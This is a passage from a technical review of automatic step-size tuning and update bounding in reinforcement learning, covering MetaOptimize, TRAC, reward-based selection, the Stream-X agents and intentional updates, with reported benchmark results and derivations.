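Metatrace's equations apply to one kind of agent, but *MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) derives a tuner that can wrap around any gradient-based optimizer, including Adam. The tuner adjusts the step-size to reduce a discounted sum of future losses, because a step-size chosen now may help or hurt only much later. Those losses are unknown when the learner chooses, so as each loss arrives, the method credits it to the earlier step-sizes that influenced it, much as an eligibility trace does for predictions.

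The full method needs second derivatives of the loss, which are expensive and noisy. The versions that Sharifnassab and colleagues tested leave them out. For a single shared step-size and no weight decay (a pull of the weights toward zero), what remains is

$$h \leftarrow \rho\,h + \Delta w, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \mu\cdot\text{normalized}\bigl(h\cdot\nabla f\bigr)$$

where Δw is the latest change in the weights, ∇f is the next gradient of the loss and ρ is the discount on future losses, unrelated to the reward discount γ. The experiments used ρ = 1, which makes h the total displacement of the weights since training began. If going further in that direction would still lower the loss, the product h·∇f is negative and α rises. If the weights have gone too far, α falls.

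An optimizer such as Adam normalizes the product, so β changes by about μ per update regardless of the size of the loss. With the default μ of 0.001, α can grow by a factor of 2.7 in 1,000 updates and by a factor of more than 20,000 in 10,000 updates. This explains why the method still worked when the initial step-size was far below the best fixed value.

The derivation also accounts for how changing α now affects later values of α. Sharifnassab and colleagues present this as the key difference from IDBD and its descendants, which ignore the effect. But by their analysis, this effect disappears from the simplified versions, so the experiments do not test it.

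Those experiments trained image classifiers on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, and a language model with 15 million weights on short children's stories. All used μ = 0.001 and started from step-sizes ten to a hundred times smaller than good fixed ones. On CIFAR10, every tested combination beat its base optimizer run with a tuned fixed step-size. On the stories, MetaOptimize beat tuned fixed step-sizes and four other automatic tuners but not a well-tuned schedule, at least within the first 30,000 updates. Separate step-sizes for different parts of the network did not improve results on ImageNet. MetaOptimize's updates took 44% longer than AdamW's on ImageNet and 13% longer on the stories.

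None of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Sharifnassab and colleagues say the method is mainly for learning on tasks that change, but they tested it only on fixed tasks and leave changing ones to future work. Two of the defaults look doubtful for an online agent. With ρ = 1, h does not discount the past, so after a change of task it would still mostly reflect the old one. The normalized update also changes β by about 0.001 each time, even when the product is pure noise. Over 12.5 million updates, random steps of that size would move β by about 3.5 in either direction, changing α by a factor of more than 30, unless a real signal corrected the drift. The same problem arose on Beam Rider, but it is much less likely to appear in the published experiments because they use batches of 100 to 256 examples.

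In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zahavy, Xu and colleagues also used meta-gradients to tune all the differentiable hyperparameters of an actor-critic's loss function. These do not include the step-size.

### TRAC

The product of the gradient and the displacement from the initial weights also drives TRAC, which Muppidi, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Fast TRAC*, designed for lifelong reinforcement learning. In this setting the task changes repeatedly, and the agent cannot go through the same sequence twice to tune its hyperparameters. Muppidi and colleagues attribute loss of plasticity to weights that drift too far from where they started. TRAC lets an ordinary optimizer compute its own weights, w_base, and then scales their displacement from the initial weights w₀ by a number S:

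$$w = w_0 + S\,(w_{\text{base}} - w_0)$$

Six small tuners add up their outputs to give S. Each tuner receives q = g·(w − w₀), where g is the gradient, and keeps two running sums:

$$C \leftarrow \rho\,C - q, \qquad V \leftarrow \rho^2 V + q^2, \qquad s = \frac{\varepsilon}{\text{erfi}(1/\sqrt2)}\;\text{erfi}\!\left(\frac{C}{\sqrt{2V}+\varepsilon}\right)$$

The six tuners differ only in their discount ρ, which ranges from 0.9 to 0.999999, so the user doesn't have to choose a value. The imaginary error function, erfi, grows faster than exponentially. The constant ε is 10⁻⁸.

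The ratio C/√V measures how consistently past gradients have favoured moving further from the start. Random gradients keep it mostly between −2 and 2. A tuner's output is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ at a ratio of 2, 7 × 10⁻⁶ at 4, about 0.02 at 5.7, and about 2 at 6.5. The weights therefore stay close to their initial values until gradients have very consistently favoured moving away. When the task changes and new gradients point back toward the start, S falls quickly, since a drop in the ratio from 5.7 to 5.6 cuts the output by about 40%. All the weights then move back toward w₀ together, in effect a partial reset.

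Muppidi and colleagues compared PPO with Adam, PPO with TRAC on top of the same Adam, and CReLU, a change to the network's units that earlier work had found to reduce loss of plasticity. In Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, they switched to a new level every 2 million steps. On Atari, they switched to a different game every 4 million steps, in two sequences of eight games. In three small control problems, they added a new fixed disturbance to the agent's observations every 200 steps. The table gives total reward over each sequence, in units of 100,000.

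| Test | TRAC | CReLU | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot (Procgen) | 12.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Dodgeball (Procgen) | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Chaser (Procgen) | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| FruitBot (Procgen) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Atari, 6 actions | 10.5 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Atari, 9 actions | 20.2 | 17.0 | 3.9 |
| CartPole | 39.6 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Acrobot | −12.9 | −13.9 | −14.3 |
| LunarLander | −8.6 | −19.4 | −21.7 |

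TRAC had the best result in every row, with 8 runs per method on the games and 25 on the control problems. The paper reports an average gain over Adam of 3,212% on Procgen, which must come mostly from FruitBot, where Adam scored almost nothing. The gains in the other three Procgen games were between 57% and 268%.

Preserved plasticity may not explain all of this gain, because Adam's step-size may have been too large. It was 0.001 on the games, the top of the range that Elsayed and colleagues searched for PPO without a buffer, and 0.01 on the control problems. Muppidi and colleagues tried both values in every environment and saw little difference, but they report nothing lower. In TRAC, S also multiplies the base optimizer's steps. S settled at 0.02 to 0.03 on Procgen and 0.005 to 0.01 on the control problems, so TRAC's weights moved as if Adam's step-size had been 2 to 3 × 10⁻⁵ on Procgen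 and 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ on the control problems. A smaller step-size might therefore have given Adam part of the gain. When Muppidi and colleagues replaced Adam with TRAC in four other lifelong-learning methods on Procgen, rewards rose less, by 10% to 22%.

If that is right, the experiments are still good evidence of robustness, because TRAC recovered from a base step-size that was probably far too large, with the same six discounts and the same ε in every test. A comparison on the control problems also supports this. Muppidi and colleagues tried 13 strengths of a fixed penalty for moving away from the initial weights, and the best strength varied between problems and even between disturbances. TRAC performed competitively with the best overall strength for each problem without any search.

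TRAC can start slowly, as expected from the size of ε. Muppidi and colleagues tried training briefly with Adam and using the resulting weights as w₀. This helped early learning on Procgen, made no significant difference on Atari, and lowered scores on the control problems. The experiments used PPO, which collects 800 to 2,000 steps of experience before each round of updates, so they do not show whether TRAC would work with noisy updates from single experiences.

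### Choosing a step-size by its reward

Meta-gradient methods tune the step-size to reduce the learner's errors, which can shrink without the agent earning more reward. *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2024) instead chooses the step-size based on reward. The method keeps ten copies of a PPO agent, each with its own step-size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻². Before each episode, a selection rule picks one copy to play, and only that copy learns from the episode.

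The best-performing rules balance regret, the reward lost by not playing the best policy. One such rule, D³RB, estimates each copy's total regret after n episodes as d√n and always plays the copy with the lowest estimate. If a copy's average reward is clearly worse than another's, the rule doubles that copy's d and so plays it less often. A copy that keeps losing a fixed amount Δ per episode then gets roughly d√N/Δ of N episodes, where d belongs to the best copy. With d = 1, Δ = 0.5 and N = 10,000, that is about 200 episodes, so nine such copies would take up about 18% of the episodes.

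Afshar and Pacchiano tested six rules on one simulated body, Humanoid, with three runs each. D³RB and a close relative learned fastest. UCB, a standard rule for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, settled on the copy that did best early and kept using it after it was no longer the best. EXP3, another standard rule, kept using all ten copies.

The copies share neither weights nor data. If a large step-size is best early and a small one later, it would be best to train one network with the large step-size and then the small one, but here the copy with the small step-size has to learn from scratch in the episodes it gets. For comparison, ten separate agents were also trained, each for a tenth of the episodes, and D³RB mostly chose the step-sizes that did well in those runs. This shows that the rule finds good step-sizes, but it doesn't measure how much reward the rule loses compared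 with using the best one from the beginning.

Donâncio and colleagues avoid the split by keeping a single DQN network and changing only its step-size. Their method, LRRL, chooses from a list of step-sizes, each with a score that determines how likely LRRL is to choose it. After a stretch of play, the score of the step-size in use rises if the average reward was higher than in recent stretches and falls if it was lower. All scores fade over time, so older results count for less.

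Choosing among five step-sizes from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, LRRL clearly beat the best fixed value in two of six Atari games, Seaquest and Breakout, and was competitive in the others. In most games it chose larger step-sizes early and smaller ones later, much like a decay schedule. It also beat every fixed value when combined with IQN, a relative of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns. With RMSProp plus momentum instead of Adam, it did worse than ordinary DQN in two of three games.

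Matching the best fixed value without a separate search is useful, but the largest value in the list is only 16 times the smallest, compared with 20,000 times for Afshar and Pacchiano. The results changed when Donâncio and colleagues used different sets of three values, and they call having to choose the list the method's main limitation. *ULTHO* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to several hyperparameters within a single run, using a selection rule that groups the candidates into clusters.

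Reward is also a slow and ambiguous signal for an online agent. A rise in reward may come from the current step-size or from learning under an earlier one, and in games with rare rewards there may be no signal for many episodes. A meta-gradient method uses a new error at every step, though the Beam Rider results show that this signal is not always useful.

### Holding the change in the policy constant

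*Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) trains a small set of weights added to large models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It adjusts the step-size so that each update changes the policy by a target amount, and this adjustment uses neither the reward nor a meta-gradient. It measures the change by the KL divergence, which is zero when the policy before and after the update gives every action the same probability. The method keeps a running estimate of how strongly the policy responds to the step-size, uses it to set α for the next update, and limits how fast α can change.

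The method requires choosing a target instead of α. Performance was similar for targets from 0.5 to 1.5 times the chosen value, and the same target worked for different sizes and initializations of the added weights and for training the whole model. The method selects the target once per benchmark, using a sweep of 30 training steps. An agent with only one attempt at its task cannot run even that short sweep, so it would need a target that carries over from another task.

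## Bounding every update: Stream-X

Stream-X keeps α fixed and uses an optimizer that bounds each update, whereas the tuners described so far adjust α while the agent learns. It is a family of streaming agents from Elsayed and colleagues that share this optimizer, starting weights that are mostly zero, eligibility traces, and normalization of the inputs, rewards and layers. The family includes Stream-TD for prediction, Stream-Q and Stream-SARSA for discrete actions, and the actor-critic agent Stream-AC. The September 2026 revision added another actor-critic, Stream-RAC, and replaced the optimizer.

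### ObGD, the 2024 optimizer

The first optimizer, Overshooting-bounded Gradient Descent (ObGD), is based on a simple test. Make an update, recompute the TD error on the same transition, and call the new error δ₊. The update removed the fraction

$$\xi = \frac{\delta - \delta_+}{\delta}$$

of the error. This is the effective step-size, and above 1 the error has changed sign, which is what overshooting means here. The most accurate way to use the test is a search that starts with α = 1 and shrinks it until ξ falls below a limit such as 0.05. But every attempt runs the network again, which is expensive for an agent that learns at every step.

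Elsayed and colleagues therefore approximate ξ. If the network is nearly linear close to its current weights, then

$$\xi \approx \alpha\, z\cdot\bigl(\nabla\hat v(S) - \gamma\nabla\hat v(S')\bigr)$$

which is the quantity that Dabney and Barto limited, with gradients in place of features. To avoid computing the gradient at the next state, they assume that no entry of the bracket is larger than 1. Then ξ is at most α‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace. They add a safety factor κ (2 for the critic and 3 for the actor) and the size of the error when it exceeds 1. The step-size becomes

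$$\alpha_{\text{ObGD}} = \frac{\alpha}{\max\bigl(1,\; \alpha\,\kappa\,\max(1,|\delta|)\,\|z\|_1\bigr)}$$

Suppose α = 1, κ = 2, ‖z‖₁ = 50 and the error is 3. The divisor is 300, so the update adds z/100 to the weights, and the absolute weight changes add up to 0.5. With an error of 300, the divisor is 30,000 and the update is again z/100, as it is for any error of 1 or more.

The crude bound is safer than the test it approximates. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* that the test can miss an overshoot when two successive states have similar gradients, because the target then moves with the prediction. With γ = 0.99, an update that raises the prediction by ten times the error raises the target by 9.9 times the error. The prediction has gone far past its original target, but the TD error has fallen by only 10%,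 so ξ is 0.1. ObGD's formula prevents this as long as no entry of the gradient exceeds 1 in magnitude, because the prediction then moves by at most 1/κ of the error.

However, ObGD can be very conservative. If λ = 0 and every entry of the gradient is 0.01, the prediction moves by only 0.5% of the error, regardless of how many weights the network has, because the bound allows for entries a hundred times larger.

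ObGD also moves the tuning from α to κ. In a network with thousands of weights, ‖z‖₁ is almost always above 0.5, so with κ = 2 the bound applies at nearly every step. The starting value of α then hardly matters, and the speed of learning depends on κ. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, used the default settings on a simulated four-legged robot. On tasks in which a robot arm and a humanoid move objects, the agents diverged quickly, and the team had to tune κ extensively for every method.

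Bounding the TD update can also cause problems when the agent learns a second task. Nilaksh and colleagues found that adding the task of predicting future internal representations helped agents that used plain gradient descent, but it improved Stream-Q only after they removed the part of the task's gradient that interfered with the TD updates. One likely reason is that ObGD makes the TD updates so small that an unbounded gradient from the second task outweighs them.

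### Why the bound changed

Elsayed and colleagues replaced ObGD because a single sum over the whole network sets the step-size for every weight. If a trace has d entries of equal size and the bound applies, each weight moves by

$$\frac{|\delta|}{\kappa\,\max(1,|\delta|)\,d}$$

With κ = 2 and an error of 1, that is 0.00005 per weight in a network of 10,000 weights and 0.0000005 in one of a million, so the same error changes each weight less in a larger network.

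The new optimizer, called StreamingOptimizer, gives each weight its own bound. Let u = δz be the full increment, before any scaling. For each weight, the optimizer keeps a running maximum m of the size of that weight's increment, which decays slowly, and divides by it:

$$m_i \leftarrow \max\bigl(\beta\, m_i,\; |u_i|\bigr), \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\frac{u_i}{m_i}$$

The maximum includes the current increment, so m_i is never smaller than |u_i|. The fraction therefore lies between −1 and 1, and no weight can move by more than α in one update, however large the error or the trace. Two earlier methods use a similar idea. AdaMax, a variant of Adam, also divides by a decaying maximum, and Autostep uses a running maximum to normalize its changes to the step-sizes.

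RMSProp has no such limit, because the average it divides by changes slowly. With a decay rate of 0.999, its updates can reach 31.6α. The table shows one weight whose increment has been 1 for a long time, jumps to 100 for a single step and then returns to 1. StreamingOptimizer uses β = 0.99995, as in the published experiments.

| Moment | RMSProp's update, in multiples of α | StreamingOptimizer's update, in multiples of α |
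|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 1 | 1 |
| At the jump | 30 | 1 |
| One step later | 0.30 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 steps later | 0.46 | 0.011 |
| 5,000 steps later | 0.97 | 0.013 |
| 92,000 steps later | 1 | 1 |

When one weight gets an unusually large increment, RMSProp takes a step 30 times its normal size, which can spoil a network in one update. StreamingOptimizer takes a normal step, but then learns from that weight's ordinary increments at about a hundredth of the usual speed. The maximum halves only every 13,863 steps, so full recovery takes about 92,000 steps. That is a small part of a 50-million-step Atari run, but a long time for an agent whose task has just changed.

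Even without rare spikes, most updates are well below α. If a weight's increments were Gaussian noise, the running maximum would be about four standard deviations, and a typical update would be about a fifth of α.

StreamingOptimizer also loses ObGD's limit on the estimated change in the prediction. It limits how far each weight moves instead, which bounds the change in the prediction only loosely. In a critic with 20,000 weights, gradient entries of 0.1 and α = 0.0002, one update could in principle move the prediction by 0.4, which is harmless if the error is 5 but a large overshoot if it is 0.01. Small errors lead to small updates at first, because the maxima still reflect larger past errors. After tens of thousands of steps with small errors, the maxima shrink and the updates grow back towards α. Adam has the same weakness, but its updates grow back sooner because it averages over fewer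 past steps.

The dependence on network size may now be reversed, with larger networks needing a lower α. If every weight can move by α, a network with ten times as many weights can change its output by up to ten times as much. The published settings suggest that this is manageable over a moderate range of sizes. Stream-Q used α = 0.0003 for Atari networks with well over 100,000 weights, and also for a network of 4,539 weights that learned a simple version of Pong from pixels on a microcontroller. On the microcontroller, the agent kept about 70 KB in memory between steps, whereas storing a million frames of the same size would take about 1 GB.

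### The other ingredients

Stream-X's optimizer limits the damage from a bad update. Its other components are meant to make bad updates rarer and to help the agent learn more from each experience.

Observation normalization subtracts each input's running mean and divides by its running standard deviation. A joint angle of 0.1 and a velocity of 50 then reach the network on the same scale, so one α can suit the weights attached to both.

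Reward scaling does the same for the targets. The ideal divisor would be the standard deviation of the returns, but a return depends on rewards that have not yet arrived. The agent instead tracks a discounted sum of past rewards, u ← γu + R, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum. If the statistics of the rewards do not change over time, this sum has the same variance as the return. Multiplying every reward in a game by 100 does not change the scaled rewards.

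Both normalizers use plain averages over everything seen so far, so after n values the newest has a weight of about 1/n. As in the tracking problem, this weight is a step-size that shrinks towards zero. If a sensor's average reading shifts after two million steps, the running mean will have moved only halfway to the new average after two million more. This helps on a fixed task because it keeps the network's inputs steady, but on a changing task Stream-X's normalizers adapt more and more slowly as the agent gets older.

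Inside the network, layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation before each activation function, so that 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The squares of the normalized values in a layer of 128 units then always add up to 128, however much the weights have grown. LeakyReLU, the activation function used here, never increases a value's magnitude, so the feature vector's squared length cannot exceed 128. Layer normalization thus puts an upper limit on this length, much as the number of active tiles fixes it in tile coding, and removes one of the ways in which feature drift changes the effect of α.

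Sparse initialization sets most of the weights to zero before training, 90% in the 2024 version and 95% in the 2026 version. Different inputs then tend to use different parts of the network, so learning about one state interferes less with predictions for others. The 2024 version zeroed the same share of weights in every layer and rounded the number up. With ten inputs and a share of 95%, this set all ten weights of every unit in the first layer to zero, so the network at first could not respond to its inputs. The 2026 version sets the total number of zeros for the whole network and lets layers with few inputs keep a larger share of their weights.

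Eligibility traces with λ = 0.8 improved Stream-AC in the 2024 tests, but they made an ordinary actor-critic trained with Adam perform even worse on Ant, a simulated four-legged body. Traces make individual updates larger, so they are probably safe only if update size is bounded.

### One setting per algorithm

The main benchmark is the one on which the untreated streaming agents mostly failed, and scores again run from 0 (random play) to 1 (the best result from any method). Each Stream-X agent used a single setting for its whole domain.

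| Method | Settings | Median normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| **58 Atari games** | | |
| Stream-SARSA | one for all games | 0.975 |
| DQN with a million stored transitions | | 0.662 |
| Q-learning, the best untreated streaming agent | best of 30 per game | 0.148 |
| **50 control tasks** | | |
| Stream-RAC | one for all tasks | 0.519 |
| The better of full SAC and full PPO on each task | | 1.000 |
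| PPO1, the best untreated streaming agent | best of 30 per task | 0.072 |

The Atari result is strong evidence of robustness in the strict sense, because the same α worked across games with very different screens and rewards. On at least half of the games, Stream-SARSA came within a few percent of the best score that any method reached. The comparison with DQN is somewhat less impressive because DQN clips its rewards, so a 10-point target and a 200-point target give the same reward. Stream-X divides rewards by a common scale, which preserves the difference. In games with both large and small rewards, this alone could put Stream-SARSA ahead.

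On the typical control task, Stream-RAC made about half as much progress over random play as the best method. Like SAC, it has a critic that learns action values and an actor that shifts its actions toward those the critic rates more highly. Stream-RAC uses each transition only once, whereas SAC reuses it many times, so some loss of performance over 5 million steps is unsurprising.

The 2024 version, which used ObGD, had longer experiments and reported more favourable results on control. Over 20 million steps on a selection of tasks, PPO's performance declined in all of them and SAC's in one, while Stream-AC kept improving. On two simulated dog tasks, standing and walking, SAC diverged before the end and Stream-AC did better than both batch methods. On Atari, Stream-Q beat DQN's published scores in nine games and trailed them in six.

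These results cannot show whether StreamingOptimizer is better than ObGD because, as Elsayed and colleagues warn, the two versions differ in their algorithms, training lengths and scoring. For example, the 2024 version gave a method zero on a task if any of its runs diverged, while the 2026 version scores only the diverged runs as random play.

The step-sizes vary little. Stream-AC uses 0.0001 for the actor and 0.0002 for the critic, Stream-RAC uses 0.0001 and 0.0003, and Stream-Q uses 0.0003. These values and β still had to be found, but they did not need adjusting for each task. A method can transfer well between tasks and still be sensitive to α on each of them, so the success of one α across tasks does not show that other values would work.

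### Optimizer or normalization

In 2024, Elsayed and colleagues tested Stream-AC on simulated bodies, removing one ingredient at a time to see how much each contributed. Replacing ObGD with Adam had the largest effect, and the agent stopped improving. It also stopped improving when observation normalization and reward scaling were removed together. Without layer normalization it did much worse, especially on the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, and without sparse initialization it learned more slowly.

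They describe the Adam in this test as well tuned, but in the same experiment they tuned it for the untreated actor-critic mainly to prevent divergence. They lowered Adam's step-size to 10⁻⁷, where the agent stopped diverging on two of the bodies. At that value a weight can move by only about 0.2 in 2 million steps, so the agent had little chance to learn. On the other two bodies it diverged even at 10⁻¹¹. The result shows that Adam is fragile in this setting, but it is a poor estimate of how well the best alternative optimizer could do.

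Sharifnassab and colleagues repeated the removals with ObGD in place throughout. The table gives Stream-AC's average return on four bodies.

| Removed from Stream-AC | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,898 | 4,830 | 2,113 | 4,920 |
| Sparse initialization | 2,039 | 2,959 | 1,695 | 610 |
| Reward scaling | 558 | 573 | 295 | 1,011 |
| Observation normalization | 3,604 | 2,503 | 1,092 | 382 |
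| Layer normalization | 2,541 | 2,666 | 737 | 651 |

A bounded optimizer is not enough on its own. Without reward scaling, Stream-AC kept only 11% to 21% of its return. On Humanoid, the hardest of the four bodies, removing any one component reduced return by at least 79%. Sparse initialization, which seemed to affect only the speed of learning in 2024, determined whether Stream-AC succeeded on Humanoid.

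Part of the need for reward scaling comes from ObGD, which treats every error above 1 as if it were 1. If the true values are in the hundreds, the critic has to approach them in tiny steps, and large and small errors produce nearly the same update. Scaling the rewards brings most errors into the range where ObGD still responds to their size. Sharifnassab and colleagues also tested their own step-size rule, which clips errors relative to their usual size, and it lost only 2% to 21% of its return when they removed reward scaling. The benefits of ObGD and reward scaling therefore depend on each other, so neither accounts for a fixed percentage of the gain.

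The 2026 revision extended the ablations to Stream-Q, on five Atari games over 25 million steps. The ablation without StreamingOptimizer uses plain gradient descent on the trace with the same α. This tests whether the rest of the recipe works without the optimizer when α is unchanged, but the best α for raw increments may be far from the best α for increments divided by their maximum. A fairer test would retune α after replacing the optimizer.

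Evidence from other groups suggests that normalization matters more on Atari than on simulated bodies. Nilaksh and colleagues and Gogianu and colleagues both trained streaming agents that learned Atari games without ObGD. But both groups replaced ObGD's bound with another way of limiting or steadying updates, so neither result shows that normalization is enough on its own. On the simulated bodies, removing either the bounded optimizer or the normalization left an agent that barely learned.

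## Setting the step-size by the change wanted in the output

StreamingOptimizer limits how far each weight can move, but the same weight change can barely affect one prediction and greatly alter another. In April 2026, Sharifnassab and colleagues proposed intentional updates, a method that fixes how much a prediction or a policy should change and then solves for the step-size that produces this change.

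### Normalized least mean squares

The idea comes from signal processing, where engineers have long used a rule called normalized least mean squares (NLMS) in adaptive filters, for example to cancel echoes on telephone lines. *A learning method for system identification* (Nagumo and Noda, 1967) introduced the original version, designed for random inputs whose statistics change over time and systems whose parameters vary slowly.

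NLMS moves a linear prediction by ηδ, where η is a chosen fraction of the error. Many weight changes would achieve this, and NLMS uses the smallest one:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{\|x\|^2 + \epsilon}\,\delta\,x$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, η is the effective step-size, so the rule is stable for any η between 0 and 2. NI's software documentation page *Normalized Least Mean Squares* gives the same range.

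NLMS lets the user set η without knowing how large the inputs are, but the best η still depends on how fast the target drifts compared with the noise, as in the tracking problem.

### Predictions from a network

For TD(0) with a network, the gradient g = ∇v̂(S) replaces the input x. To first order, the update αδg moves the prediction by α‖g‖²δ, and setting this equal to ηδ gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta}{\|g\|^2}$$

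The table works this out for η = 0.1 and a TD error of 2, in two states whose gradients differ in length.

| | ‖g‖² = 4 | ‖g‖² = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-size α | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| Change in the prediction | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Length of the weight change | 0.1 | 0.01 |

No constant α suits both states. At 0.025, the second state's error would go from 2 to −18, and at 0.00025, an update in the first state would remove only 0.1% of the error. The bounds in SwiftTD and ObGD can only shrink an update, but this rule also enlarges updates where the gradient is small. It measures the change in the output against the target from before the update, so it detects overshoots that the test behind ObGD can miss.

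The full algorithm, Intentional TD, also divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, as RMSProp does. The step-size formula accounts for this scaling, which removes a weakness of RMSProp. If every entry of the gradient grows tenfold at once, RMSProp's running average lags behind, so its first step is about 9.5 times its usual length. The gradient is also ten times larger, so the prediction moves about 95 times as far as usual for the same error. Intentional TD reduces α enough to keep the change in the prediction at ηδ.

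Intentional Q-learning applies the same rule to the value of the chosen action.

### Why the obvious formula fails with a trace

Replacing the gradient with the eligibility trace z, so that α = η/‖z‖², makes updates too small when the trace is long.

Suppose the gradient g stays the same for many steps, with γλ = 0.792. The trace z builds up to 4.8g, so ‖z‖² is about 23 times ‖g‖². An update along z changes the current prediction 4.8 times as much as one along g, but dividing by ‖z‖² instead of ‖g‖² makes the step-size about 23 times smaller, so the prediction moves by only 21% of the intended amount.

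Sharifnassab and colleagues instead set a target for all the affected predictions together. They square the change in each past state's prediction, discount it by γλ for every step since the agent was there, and add up the results. The square root of this sum should be at most η|δ|. Checking this exactly would require the gradients of all earlier states, so they use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to obtain an upper bound that needs only two numbers. Leaving out the scaling of individual weights, the step-size is

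$$\alpha = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\bar\sigma\,\|z\|^2}}$$

where σ̄ is a running average of ‖g‖² over the stretch of experience that the trace covers. The next table shows how much of the intended change each formula produces in the current prediction, if all the gradients have the same length and the trace has stopped growing.

| Gradients along the trace | α = η/‖z‖² | α = η/√(σ̄‖z‖²) |
|---|---|---|
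| All the same | 21% | 100% |
| All at right angles to each other | 37% | 61% |

The derivation uses a discounted sum of the squared gradients, but the algorithm uses an average, which settles at a value 4.8 times smaller. The combined change can therefore reach about 2.2 times the limit in the derivation. The current prediction moves furthest, by 2.2 times the intended amount, when a large gradient follows a series of tiny ones, because the average is still small. With η = 0.5, the value used for the critic, such an update overshoots the target by only 10% of the error.

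Intentional TD also clips any TD error that exceeds 20 times the usual size, measured over roughly the last 5,000 steps. This measure includes the new error, so a large error raises its own clipping limit. For example, an error 1,000 times the previous usual size is clipped to about 280 times that size.

### The policy version

Since an actor has no target value, Intentional Policy Gradient controls the change in log π(A|S), the log-probability of the action the agent chose. It divides the TD error by its average absolute size, so that a typical error becomes 1 or −1, and then sets α so that a typical update changes the log-probability by about η.

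With η = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, this is a change of about 5% in the probability. If the agent takes an action that had a probability of 0.40 and the outcome is better than predicted by a typical amount, the probability rises to about 0.42. If the error is three times its usual size, the probability rises to about 0.46. Multiplying every reward by 100 does not affect these changes once the averages have adjusted.

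The log-probability is an easily computed substitute for the KL divergence between the old and new policies. For small updates, this divergence is about half the average squared change in log-probability over all actions, or roughly 0.001 here. Earlier methods controlled the KL divergence directly but estimated it from batches of experience, which a streaming agent does not have.

Earlier evidence suggested that a step-size in these units transfers better between tasks. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) compared normalized and unnormalized step-sizes for the natural policy gradient, a method that measures updates by how much they change the policy. A normalized step-size worked across several versions of swimming, hopping and walking tasks. The best unnormalized step-size for one task often made learning diverge on another, and no single unnormalized value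 suited all phases of training.

### One setting per family of tasks

Sharifnassab and colleagues tested the methods with the networks and most of the preprocessing of the 2024 Stream-X agents. Intentional AC, which uses Intentional TD for the critic and Intentional Policy Gradient for the actor, learned to control simulated bodies in the standard tasks for the physics simulator MuJoCo and in the larger DM Control suite. Intentional Q-learning played the miniature games of MinAtar and full Atari games. Each learning curve averages 30 runs, and every agent used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8.

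| Tasks | Length of a run | η | Values tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 5 million steps | 0.5 for the critic, 0.05 for the actor | 1/2 and 1/3 for the critic, 1/20 and 1/30 for the actor |
| DM Control | 5 million steps | same as MuJoCo | none |
| MinAtar | 5 million steps | 0.25 | 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6 |
| Atari | 200 million frames | 0.25 | 1/4 and 1/6 |

On MuJoCo, Intentional AC improved on Stream-AC and in several tasks closed most of the gap to agents that learn from a replay buffer. On the four tasks with published final returns for both methods, Intentional AC's return was higher by 5% on HalfCheetah, 7% on Hopper, 13% on Ant and 27% on Humanoid. The differences on HalfCheetah and Hopper are small enough to be noise.

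The DM Control experiments are the strictest test of robustness because they kept the settings used on MuJoCo. Intentional AC also did better than the streaming baselines there, but it was unstable in many runs of Finger-turn, where a simulated finger rotates an object to a target position. Sharifnassab and colleagues then reduced both values of η fivefold, to 0.1 for the critic and 0.01 for the actor, and performance improved substantially. A fraction of the error is easier to interpret than a raw step-size, but the best fraction still differs between tasks.

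On MinAtar and Atari, Intentional Q-learning learned reliably and was competitive with DQN. The Atari setting is weaker evidence of transfer than the DM Control one because it came from a small search on Atari itself, although that search gave the same value as on MinAtar.

A separate test measured prediction without control. Stream-AC first trained a policy for each MuJoCo task, and a new critic then learned to predict that fixed policy's returns. Intentional TD had a lower error than Stream-TD throughout learning.

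All these comparisons used the 2024 version of Stream-X, with ObGD, as the baseline. The September 2026 benchmark of Elsayed and colleagues does not include Intentional AC, so intentional updates have not been compared directly with StreamingOptimizer. In principle, intentional updates should do better when errors are small. In the example of a critic with 20,000 weights, StreamingOptimizer could move a prediction by 0.4 when the error was only 0.01, while the step-size in Intentional TD with η = 0.5 would be set to make a change of 0.005.

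The method also needs little computation. Sharifnassab and colleagues estimate that one SAC update takes about 140 times as much arithmetic as one Intentional AC update. Given the same total computation as Intentional AC, SAC took only about 36,000 steps and had barely begun to learn on most bodies. This comparison matters for a robot with a weak processor, but not for one whose experience is hard to collect.

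### What the new rule makes unnecessary

Sharifnassab and colleagues removed the same components, one at a time, from Intentional AC and Stream-AC. Each cell of the table gives Intentional AC's average return, then Stream-AC's.

| Removed | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,513 / 4,898 | 5,064 / 4,830 | 2,254 / 2,113 | 6,227 / 4,920 |
| Sparse initialization | 3,818 / 2,039 | 4,513 / 2,959 | 2,001 / 1,695 | 2,503 / 610 |
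| Reward scaling | 5,423 / 558 | 3,986 / 573 | 2,094 / 295 | 5,534 / 1,011 |
| Observation normalization | 4,509 / 3,604 | 4,274 / 2,503 | 1,067 / 1,092 | 718 / 382 |
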